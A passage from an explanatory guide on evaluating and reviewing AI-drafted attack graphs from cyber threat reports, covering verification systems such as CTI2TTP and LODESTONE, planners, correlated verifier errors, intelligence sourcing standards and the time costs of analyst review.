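The system costs more to run because it calls the model about 48 times per report. With GPT-4o, each report cost $0.23 and took 92 seconds, compared with $0.01 and 6 seconds for step-by-step prompting. The 92 seconds is still short compared with the time an analyst spends reading a report.

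### What CTI2TTP can still get wrong

Verification rejected correct techniques 24 times in the 150 reports. One report described attackers running code through a Windows function called EnumDeviceMonitor. The experts had labelled this Process Injection, but the verifier rejected the label because the span didn't show the code entering another process. The rejection was defensible by a strict standard of evidence, since the experts had inferred that detail.

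The scoring also misses some errors. Cheng and colleagues compared the techniques found anywhere in a report with the experts' list, so a correct technique linked to the wrong span of text still counted as correct. Because the system uses only parent techniques, the test couldn't detect an unsupported sub-technique such as Domain Accounts.

Background mentions are a bigger problem for attack graphs. The verification prompt has the model decide whether the span supports the technique, but not whether the action was part of the attack in question. In the fictional report, the sentence about Mimikatz describes stealing passwords from memory, which fits the definition of OS Credential Dumping. The unsupported box could therefore pass with a high score and a real quotation.

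An obvious fix is to also ask whether the passage describes something that happened in this intrusion. A developer would have to test this, because when Qian told models to extract only what was central to an attack, they still listed too many techniques.

### What retrieving definitions repairs

CTI2TTP checks a technique against its official description after the model proposes it. Other systems retrieve entries before the model answers. These entries can supply techniques that MITRE added or redefined after the model was trained, and details of definitions that the model reproduces inaccurately.

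*IntelEX* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early system, combined both uses. For each part of a report, it retrieved the three most similar entries from a catalogue of 253 techniques. A separate model with no memory of the earlier steps then compared each candidate's description with the whole report. In a test on eight reports, retrieval reduced missed techniques, and the separate model reduced wrong ones.

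On 16 reports, IntelEX had a precision of 82% with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with the larger GPT-4o (both 2024 models), while recall was almost the same. The larger model added more wrong techniques, so a more capable model didn't remove the need for a strict final check.

A system that retrieves too few ATT&CK entries can miss the right one. According to *CTIFoundry* (2026), a set of tools and instructions for AI agents that work with threat intelligence, the right entry often ranks between fifth and tenth in a search. Its instructions call for fetching ten entries. A system that fetches only three would miss any entry ranked that low.

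Some systems narrow the search by choosing the tactic first, then looking only at techniques that serve it. *Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) sorted the errors left by a system of this kind:

| Cause of error | Share |
|---|---|
| It chose the wrong tactic, which led to the wrong candidates | 35% |
| It confused techniques with similar meanings | 28% |
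| It missed some of several techniques in one text | 22% |
| ATT&CK didn't cover the technique | 10% |
| The text was too vague | 5% |

A technique can also be wrong even when its tactic is right. The best method in Haque and colleagues' tests, which used retrieval, produced 65 wrong techniques, and 38 of them (58%) shared a tactic with the most similar correct technique.

A technique's definition contains no information about the attack. The full entry for OS Credential Dumping would help a model recognise Mimikatz as an example of the technique, but it can't show whether anyone used Mimikatz in this intrusion. Having the entry could even make the model more likely to add the technique without evidence.

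### When the verifier shares the drafter's mistakes

CTI2TTP uses the same model to propose techniques and to verify them, so a misunderstanding in the proposal stage can recur in the final verification stage. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family. Models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their outputs were more similar.

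Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't solve this. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They judged each answer in a new conversation that didn't name the model that had written it. The models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Neither study used threat reports, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

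Repeating the check has limited value for the same reason. Suppose a verifier always accepts a share b of the false claims, because it misunderstands them every time, and accepts each of the others with probability a. After k checks, the share of false claims still in the graph is

b + (1 − b) × aᵏ

If b is 10% and a is 20%, then 28% of the false claims survive one check, 14% survive two and 11% survive three. Further checks cannot bring the share below 10%.

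*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. It recommends checking a set of known errors twice to see how strongly the two results depend on each other. If the dependence is strong, a team should stop adding checks and instead use a verifier from another model family or a different source of evidence.

A different model helps only if it is given the necessary information. Two models that read the same five sentences will both miss the heading "Earlier campaigns" above them. For an attack graph, additional evidence could come from the rest of the page, a screenshot that the pipeline dropped, or the organisation's own logs.

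### LODESTONE's citations

*LODESTONE* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses logs in this way. The system starts from a security alert on one computer and looks for published articles that explain the alert.

LODESTONE first narrows the logs to events that seem related to the alert. The 27 test cases averaged about 270,000 logged events, including 159 from the attack. LODESTONE kept an average of 484 events, including 89% of the attack events. It then searches 713 articles, which a language model has already converted into knowledge graphs, and matches the events to statements in the articles it finds. A small model does the matching eight times with the options in different orders, and the system keeps a match that appears at least four times.

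Another model writes the report. It describes the steps in chronological order, with one fact per step, and cites the source sentences. It leaves out any unsupported step.

This evidence can be precise. Under the researchers' rules for labelling matches, if an installer opens a file called helper.exe, writes it to disk and then starts it, the write is evidence that the installer created the file, and the start is evidence that it ran the file. Opening the file is evidence of neither.

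Combining logs and articles produced better reports than either source did alone:

| Evidence given to the report writer | Score for describing steps | Facts recovered | Attack named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events only | 73% | 62% | 32% |
| Article text only | 72% | 52% | 91% |
| Matched events and articles | 82% | 70% | 91% |

A language model graded the reports. Three of the researchers agreed with 88% to 90% of its grades on a sample of steps, but they could see the grades while judging the steps, which may have influenced them.

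Citations didn't stop the system from reporting attacks that hadn't happened. When Huang and colleagues ran it on harmless activity, 15 of its 44 reports (34%) described an attack. Harmless programs also write files and contact servers, so a model can match something they did to a real sentence about malware.

The matching results suggest why. LODESTONE linked an average of 24.8 groups of identical events per case to statements in articles, but experts had confirmed matches for only 6.9 of the groups it could choose from. By the experts' labels, at most about 28% of the linked groups could be right. Some of the others may have been preparatory events, such as opening a file before writing to it, which the experts didn't count as matches.

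LODESTONE also doesn't check causal links. The arrows between stages in its reference graphs mean only that one stage came before another, and the researchers didn't score them. They didn't test whether the knowledge graphs match the articles either, so an invented relationship there would go undetected.

### Planners that test whether steps are feasible

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It can check whether the steps of an attack could work in a given order. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AURORA, which uses a planner to build realistic attacks for testing defences.

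In AURORA, a language model turns the instructions for attack tools into actions, each with preconditions and effects. For example, stealing passwords from memory requires administrator rights and yields passwords. The planner adds an action to a chain only if all its preconditions hold and its effects help a later action or the final goal. It would therefore reject a chain in which attackers send out data before collecting it.

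AURORA starts with a description of the target network, including its software and known vulnerabilities. Threat reports seldom include one, so anyone using a planner to check a graph drawn from a report would have to fill in much of the starting state.

A planner could accept the wrong graph and reject the correct one. In the fictional report, someone logs in with an administrator's password, and none of the five findings explains how they got it. A planner limited to those findings would reject the chain, although it matches the report. It would accept the draft with OS Credential Dumping, because that step supplies a password, provided someone had added the administrator rights the step needs. A model can also invent a step to fill such a gap, as Hou and colleagues' repair stage did for Deep Panda.

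The result also depends on how well the conditions describe real computers. Varunsegar (*Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques*, 2026) tested this by running 16 attack techniques on a Windows machine and writing planner actions for 13 of them. One test used an administrator's account to reach another machine over the network. It failed at first, then succeeded with the same command and account once one Windows setting was changed. A planner whose only condition was "the user has administrator rights" would have accepted the step in both cases.

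The planner also accepted a four-step attack that included stealing passwords from memory. All 11 attempts at that technique had failed on the test machine, but Varunsegar had given the action a placeholder condition, so the planner treated the step as possible. Antivirus software and missing files caused some of the failures, so the technique might work elsewhere. The example still shows that a planner checks written conditions, which may differ from what happened on the machine.

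### A test for a link

Feasibility and time order are both weaker than the claim that an arrow usually makes. A more direct test has three parts: name the passage that supports the link, state the relation that the passage describes, and list any other explanation that it leaves open. Here is the test applied to three possible links for the fictional report:

| Link | Passage | Relation it states | Other explanations |
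|---|---|---|---|
| Email attachment to PowerShell | "The attachment ran a PowerShell script" | The attachment started the script | None |
| PowerShell to OS Credential Dumping | None about this intrusion | None | Nobody stole a password from memory |
| PowerShell to Valid Accounts | "Two days later, someone logged in" | The login came after the script | The intruder bought the password, guessed it or found it in a file |

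The test supports only the link from the attachment to the script. The graph should show the script and the login as a sequence, or as a conjecture listed with its alternatives. A tool could store all three answers with the link, much as TRACE-CTI stores the sentence and model behind each technique.

Software could help with each part. A text search can confirm that the passage exists. A verifier can compare the passage with written definitions of "came after", "needed" and "produced", as CTI2TTP's verifier does with definitions of techniques. A planner could look for other explanations by removing the earlier step and searching for another way to reach the later one. If it found one, the earlier step might not have been necessary. Finding none wouldn't prove that the step was necessary, because the planner's library of actions might be incomplete.

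Researchers have evaluated some of these parts separately. CTI2TTP evaluates the passage by testing evidence spans, but only for single actions, not for links. Liu and colleagues evaluated the relation by scoring the order of steps drawn from logs, and Hou and colleagues did so by scoring the preconditions and postconditions that models drew from reports. Neither score measures whether a particular sentence supports a particular link.

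CTI2TTP, LODESTONE and the two planner studies don't test for other explanations that a report leaves open. Such a test would need reports in which experts had listed every explanation the text allows for each pair of connected steps.

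## How an analyst should review an AI-drafted attack graph

Automatic checks can remove invalid identifiers and invented quotations from a drafted graph. An analyst still has to decide whether each quoted passage describes this attack and whether one step led to the next. Security and intelligence organisations already have rules for such decisions, and these rules make up most of a good review procedure.

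### Rules that already exist

In *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK Mapping*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells analysts to find a behaviour in the report and research it before choosing a tactic, a technique and, if the text has enough detail, a sub-technique. CISA also warns against choosing a technique on too little evidence and recommends comparing the result with another analyst's. A model's draft often contains only the chosen technique, so a reviewer can't see which behaviour in the report the technique is based on.

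In its current guide to drawing attack flows, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense asks authors to describe each action in detail instead of repeating the technique's name. For NotPetya, "Exploits remote services" is a poor description, and a better one names the flaw the malware looked for and the backdoor it installed. An older and fuller version, the *Best Practices Guide*, also covers the choice of source. It recommends first-hand reports that separate facts from assumptions and assessments, and advises against news stories and summaries. A model can produce a complete-looking graph from either kind of source.

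The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has two directives that apply well to attack graphs. The first, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements, to state any assumption that bridges an important gap, and to consider other explanations. Diagrams have to meet the same standards as text, so a graph that shows reported and guessed steps in the same way doesn't meet them.

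The other directive, ICD 206, is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It requires a citation wherever a specific part of an analysis depends on a source, preferably to the most original source available. References that only give background go in a separate list. A graph that cites a whole report once doesn't meet the citation requirement, because readers can't tell which sentence supports which box.

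The Admiralty code, which NATO members use to grade intelligence, combines a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source with a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. According to Pangea Research, a website about intelligence methods, B2 means that the source has a strong record and the information fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. Analysts judge the letter and the number separately because a reliable company can publish a doubtful claim. Without such grades, a step that the company saw in its own logs looks the same on an attack graph as one it repeated from a newspaper.

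ODNI's directives don't bind private companies, but experts at a February 2020 conference agreed that the concepts behind ICD 203 also apply to the private sector (*Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference*, 2020). *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, identifies one of the directive's unproven assumptions as the idea that people can apply its standards consistently. A team that adopts these rules could have two people grade the same few graphs and discuss where they differ.

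### Read the report before the draft

The reviewer should read the report before opening the draft. A finished graph can bias what a reviewer notices, as the trial with phishing emails suggests. While reading, the reviewer lists the attacker's actions in order, including any that appear only in screenshots or tables. No trial has tested this order on attack graphs, but it adds little time because the reviewer has to read the report anyway.

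The analyst should also judge the source at this stage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of an article by the security company Trellix on WhisperGate, malware that destroys data. The article concentrates on defensive measures and takes its facts from a technical report by the same company, so an analyst should use the technical report instead. If a model drafted its graph from the article, rerunning the model on the technical report may be quicker than correcting the draft.

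### Check each technique against its passage

For each box, the reviewer finds the supporting passage and checks that it describes this attack, meets the technique's definition, and has enough detail to support any sub-technique the box names. A model's explanation of its choice can't replace this check.

Drafts published by Chen and colleagues show why. They come from Microsoft's Threat Research Agent (TRA), a system that searches for related articles, drafts a report and checks details against outside databases. One draft describes a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up of about 13,000 MikroTik routers. It lists eight techniques, each with a confidence level and a justification. At least four have problems that a reviewer could find by comparing the justifications with the definitions and the rest of the draft:

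| Technique and confidence | Justification in the draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts, high | The attackers used stolen credentials | The draft's account of the attack describes a built-in administrator account with a blank password |
| Spearphishing Link, medium | Emails delivered fake invoices with malware | The emails contained a zip file, which fits Spearphishing Attachment |
| Software Deployment Tools, medium | PowerShell scripts installed malware | The definition covers central tools for managing an organisation's computers |
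| Internal Proxy, medium | The routers relayed traffic for other machines | The definition covers relaying traffic inside a compromised network |

Valid Accounts may still be the right technique, because it has a sub-technique for default accounts. But a team that believed the wrong justification would look for stolen passwords to reset, when it should look for routers that still have a blank password.

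Another common problem is listing a technique because a flaw allows it, without evidence that anyone used it. A draft about attacks on Ivanti's remote-access products lists the technique Valid Accounts because one flaw lets a logged-in attacker gain greater privileges. But the draft mentions only that attackers might exploit this flaw together with another, so the technique is conjecture.

### Check and grade each link

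After approving two boxes, the reviewer should check the arrow between them using the three-part test from the previous section (passage, relation and other explanations). If the passage supports only an order of events, the reviewer should label the arrow as a sequence or remove it.

The reviewer then marks every box and link as stated, implied, conjectured or contradicted. This grade should stay separate from the confidence value. ICD 203 similarly distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement, and forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence.

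In Attack Flow, the reviewer can record the grade and the passage in the action's description or, for a conjectured link, in a condition between the two actions. Under ICD 203, analysts should also identify evidence that would change a judgement. In an attack graph, the reviewer might note that the server's login records would settle the question.

### Look for what the draft left out

Checking the boxes in the draft graph can't reveal any that the draft left out, so the reviewer compares the draft with the list made during the first reading, then returns to the report to look for anything missing from both.

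Another of Microsoft's published drafts, on the EAGERBEE malware found at internet providers and government bodies, lists only one technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter. A reviewer who checked only that entry would overlook almost the whole attack. The draft's account of it mentions exploitation of a flaw in Exchange email servers, malicious libraries loaded through Windows services, code injected into legitimate processes, and encrypted contact with the attackers' server.

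Some reported actions don't match any ATT&CK technique, and the reviewer shouldn't assign one anyway. In the MuddyWater report, the attackers used a canary token, a hidden marker that alerts its owner when someone opens a file. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found no suitable technique, so it named the action "Canary Token Execution" and left it without a technique number.

The graph should also show gaps in the report. Under the Center's guide, it should open with a condition if nobody knows how the attacker got in, and close with one if nobody knows the effect on the victim. A reviewer should be suspicious of a draft without such conditions, because investigators rarely find everything.

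### Settle the conjectures that matter

Most conjectures can stay in the graph if they are clearly labeled. If an important decision depends on one, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the report. Original records, such as the victim's login records, are usually best. Another first-hand report may help, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends comparing several when the order of events is unclear.

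If the evidence isn't available, the analyst can ask the report's author. A specific factual question, such as "Which machine did the administrator's login come from?", works better than "Is this graph right?", because the author may say yes to the second just because the graph looks plausible.

If the team has to act before an answer arrives, the analyst should leave the claim marked as conjectured. The people deciding can then weigh the risks of acting on it against those of ignoring it.

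### Record the approval and correct mistakes

It is better to record an approval for each claim, with the reviewer's name, the date, the passage and the grade, because a single signature on a 30-claim graph doesn't show which claims the reviewer checked. The record for the whole graph should include the ATT&CK version and a copy of the report, since a web page can change. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources for at least a year.

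The record should also state what the model contributed. A supplementary US standard, ICS 206-01, has covered citations of AI tools since December 2024. Pangea Research explains that the standard requires citations to give enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed, because a different model version, prompt or setting can change the result. Federal News Network reports that companies can also use the standard because it is unclassified.

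Naming the drafting program, as in "drafted with Attack Flow", may not be enough to identify the setup a team used. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) lets teams generate flows through its hosted version of Attack Flow with their own API key (a code that gives access to a service), or run the drafting service on their own systems.

If a reviewer later withdraws a claim, the team should send a short explanation of what changed to everyone who received the graph, which requires a list of recipients. ICD 203 also requires an explanation when a major judgement changes. The team should check any detection rules or reports that used the claim. STIX lets the creator of an object mark it as revoked, but an arrow in Attack Flow isn't an object, so correcting one means publishing a new version of the action it starts from.

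In an emergency, a team may have to share a draft before anyone has reviewed it. In a similar case, ICD 206 lets an agency send out an urgent report without full sourcing, but the agency must reissue it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. A security team could label its draft as unreviewed and follow the same rule, probably with a much shorter deadline.

### The fictional graph after review

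The procedure gives these results for the five boxes and four links in the fictional draft:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearphishing Attachment | Findings 1 and 2 | Stated | Keep |
| PowerShell | Finding 2 | Stated | Keep |
| OS Credential Dumping | Finding 5, about the group's past | Conjectured | Remove, and list Mimikatz as background |
| Valid Accounts | Finding 3 | Stated | Keep |
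| Exfiltration to Cloud Storage | Finding 4 | Stated | Keep |
| Attachment → PowerShell | Finding 2 | Stated | Keep |
| PowerShell → OS Credential Dumping | None | Conjectured | Remove |
| OS Credential Dumping → Valid Accounts | None | Conjectured | Remove |
| Valid Accounts → Exfiltration | Findings 3 and 4 | Implied | Keep, with a stated assumption |

The last link is weaker than the first because the report places the login and the copying on the same server but doesn't confirm that the same person did both. The link counts as implied only if one intruder did both, so the analyst should write that assumption into the graph. The file server's logs could confirm the assumption by showing which account copied the files.

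The search for omissions finds two more actions. The employee opened the attachment, which ATT&CK covers under User Execution, and the script contacted an outside server. The report doesn't explain what the script sent or received, so the second action gets a description but no technique number. The corrected graph looks like this:

```
Spearphishing Attachment → User Execution → PowerShell → Contact with outside server

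        (Two days pass. The report states no connection.)

OPEN QUESTION: How did the intruder obtain the administrator's account?
   Stolen from the employee's workstation
   OR found in a file
   OR guessed
   OR bought
        ↓
Valid Accounts → Exfiltration to Cloud Storage
```

All four answers to the open question are conjectures, and the list may be incomplete.

The correction changes what the victim's incident responders do next. Working from the draft, they would search the employee's workstation for signs of password theft. With the corrected graph, they would still reset the administrator's password immediately, but would then trace the login to find out which machine it came from and when someone first used the account without a good explanation. If that first unexplained use was before the email arrived, the email can't explain how the intruder got the account. If the login came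 from the employee's workstation, password theft from that machine becomes more likely and is worth searching for.

Other organisations that read the report can't search the victim's logs, but they can still act on the steps the report supports, for example by checking for unusual administrator logins to file servers followed by large uploads to cloud storage. They can also ask the company that published the report how the intruder got the account.

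### What Microsoft's experts thought of the drafts

Chen and colleagues' *CyberThreat-Eval*, which used data from analysts' daily work at Microsoft, is the best available evidence on how professionals judge AI drafts. Reviewers often described drafts from models working alone as accurate but too sparse, and wanted more about an attacker's history, usual victims and tools.

The experts were more positive about drafts from TRA. One was impressed that the MikroTik draft mentioned the blank administrator password, a detail the expert had missed after reading several articles. Another praised the Ivanti draft for conveying that the link to a suspected group was uncertain. One expert liked the EAGERBEE draft's recommendations but found that it pulled in "too much". That draft mentions about ten names of hacking groups and clusters. Some analysts also found it convenient to have everything in one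 place.

These are selected comments published by the team that built the system, so they don't show how often experts were satisfied. The MikroTik draft contains a useful discovery, but it also has at least four doubtful techniques. A useful discovery may make a reviewer more inclined to trust the rest of a draft.

The experts' wish for more detail can conflict with the need for evidence. In one comparison, they preferred a longer summary of an attack by the group Water Gamayun and considered the shorter one too sparse to act on. But the longer summary included a detail that isn't in the reference text the researchers supplied, that the group had been active since at least April 2024. Such details are useful in a profile of the group if they are correct, but adding details that aren't in the source to an attack graph produces unsupported steps.

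The study also measured how well the models identified techniques, using 1,565 techniques labelled by experts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of them had extra training on Microsoft's security data:

| Model | Precision alone | Precision with TRA | Recall alone | Recall with TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| o3-mini | 35% | 42% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, further trained | 24% | 25% | 18% | 18% |
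| GPT-4o-mini, further trained | 18% | 21% | 14% | 14% |

TRA improved precision by 1 to 7 points, but recall fell slightly for every model, although two of the changes are too small to show after rounding. The larger gains mentioned in the study's discussion don't match its full results. Even the best combination produced more wrong techniques than correct ones and missed about five out of six correct techniques.

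A reviewer shouldn't take a clear and accurate summary as a sign that the list of techniques is also right. On a scale from 1 to 5, o3-mini's explanations of what caused an attack scored 4.6 for accuracy, but only 35% of its techniques were right. GPT-4o gave the accuracy scores for the explanations, after the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with experts more than 95% of the time.

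### What review costs

These checks could take as long as drawing the graph by hand. Chen and colleagues don't measure how much analyst time their system saves, and SentinelOne's timings don't include a full review of an attack graph.

A simple calculation shows when a draft is worth having. Let h be the time an analyst needs to find and write one claim by hand, c the time to check a drafted claim, and r the extra time to remove a wrong one. If a share p of the drafted claims is right, the average time saved per claim is

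p × h − c − (1 − p) × r

The draft saves time when p > (c + r) / (h + r). The time spent reading the report doesn't affect this threshold because the analyst must read it either way. Missing claims don't affect it either, if finding them takes as long with a draft as without one.

Suppose an analyst takes 5 minutes to write a technique by hand, 2 to check a drafted one and 1 more to remove it if it is wrong. With these invented times, a draft saves time only if its precision is above (2 + 1) / (5 + 1), or 50%. The analyst would lose about 1.3 minutes per drafted technique at GPT-4o's precision of 28%, and save about 1.3 minutes at 72%, the best precision in Vasan and colleagues' tests on sandbox logs. On these assumptions, the objection holds for GPT-4o's lists of techniques but may not hold for those from newer models.

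Links are harder to check than steps. An analyst has to find both steps, read what connects them and consider other explanations, which is most of the work of drawing the link. If checking takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the threshold rises to 83%. In Vasan and colleagues' test with STIX files, no model got more than 71% of its links right. Those weren't links between attack steps, but the result suggests that a team could have the model draft the steps and the analyst add the links.

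Writing the whole graph by hand makes sense when a report is short. An experienced analyst could probably graph the fictional intrusion from its five findings faster than they could check nine drafted claims. Writing by hand can also be better when a report is vague, because a model is likely to fill more gaps with claims the report doesn't support, which the reviewer then has to remove.

An analyst should fully check any claim that will appear in a published graph, help identify the attacker or justify an action that is hard to reverse, such as shutting down a server. If time is short, the analyst can use confidence scores to decide which of these claims to check first, but a high score isn't a reason to skip any of them.

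A sample is enough when the team needs only an overall picture, such as which techniques appear most often in a thousand old reports. It can't show that any particular unchecked claim is right. If an analyst checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the analyst can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, assuming that errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster within reports, so the analyst should spread the sample over many reports and also review several in full. It also helps to check some examples of each of the most common techniques, because a model may repeat the same mistake.

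Analysts can also use a draft to check their own work. For an important report, the analyst can draw the graph first, then compare it with the model's version and check only the differences. This takes longer than working alone, but the draft can't influence the analyst's first graph, and it may reveal something the analyst overlooked, as it did with the MikroTik password. The comparison won't catch a mistake that the analyst and the model both made.

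Having the publisher review the graph can also save time when many organisations use it. If 50 teams each spend an hour checking an unreviewed draft, they spend 50 hours in total. The publisher could instead check it once and attach the passages and grades, so that each team would need to re-examine only the claims that affect its own decisions.
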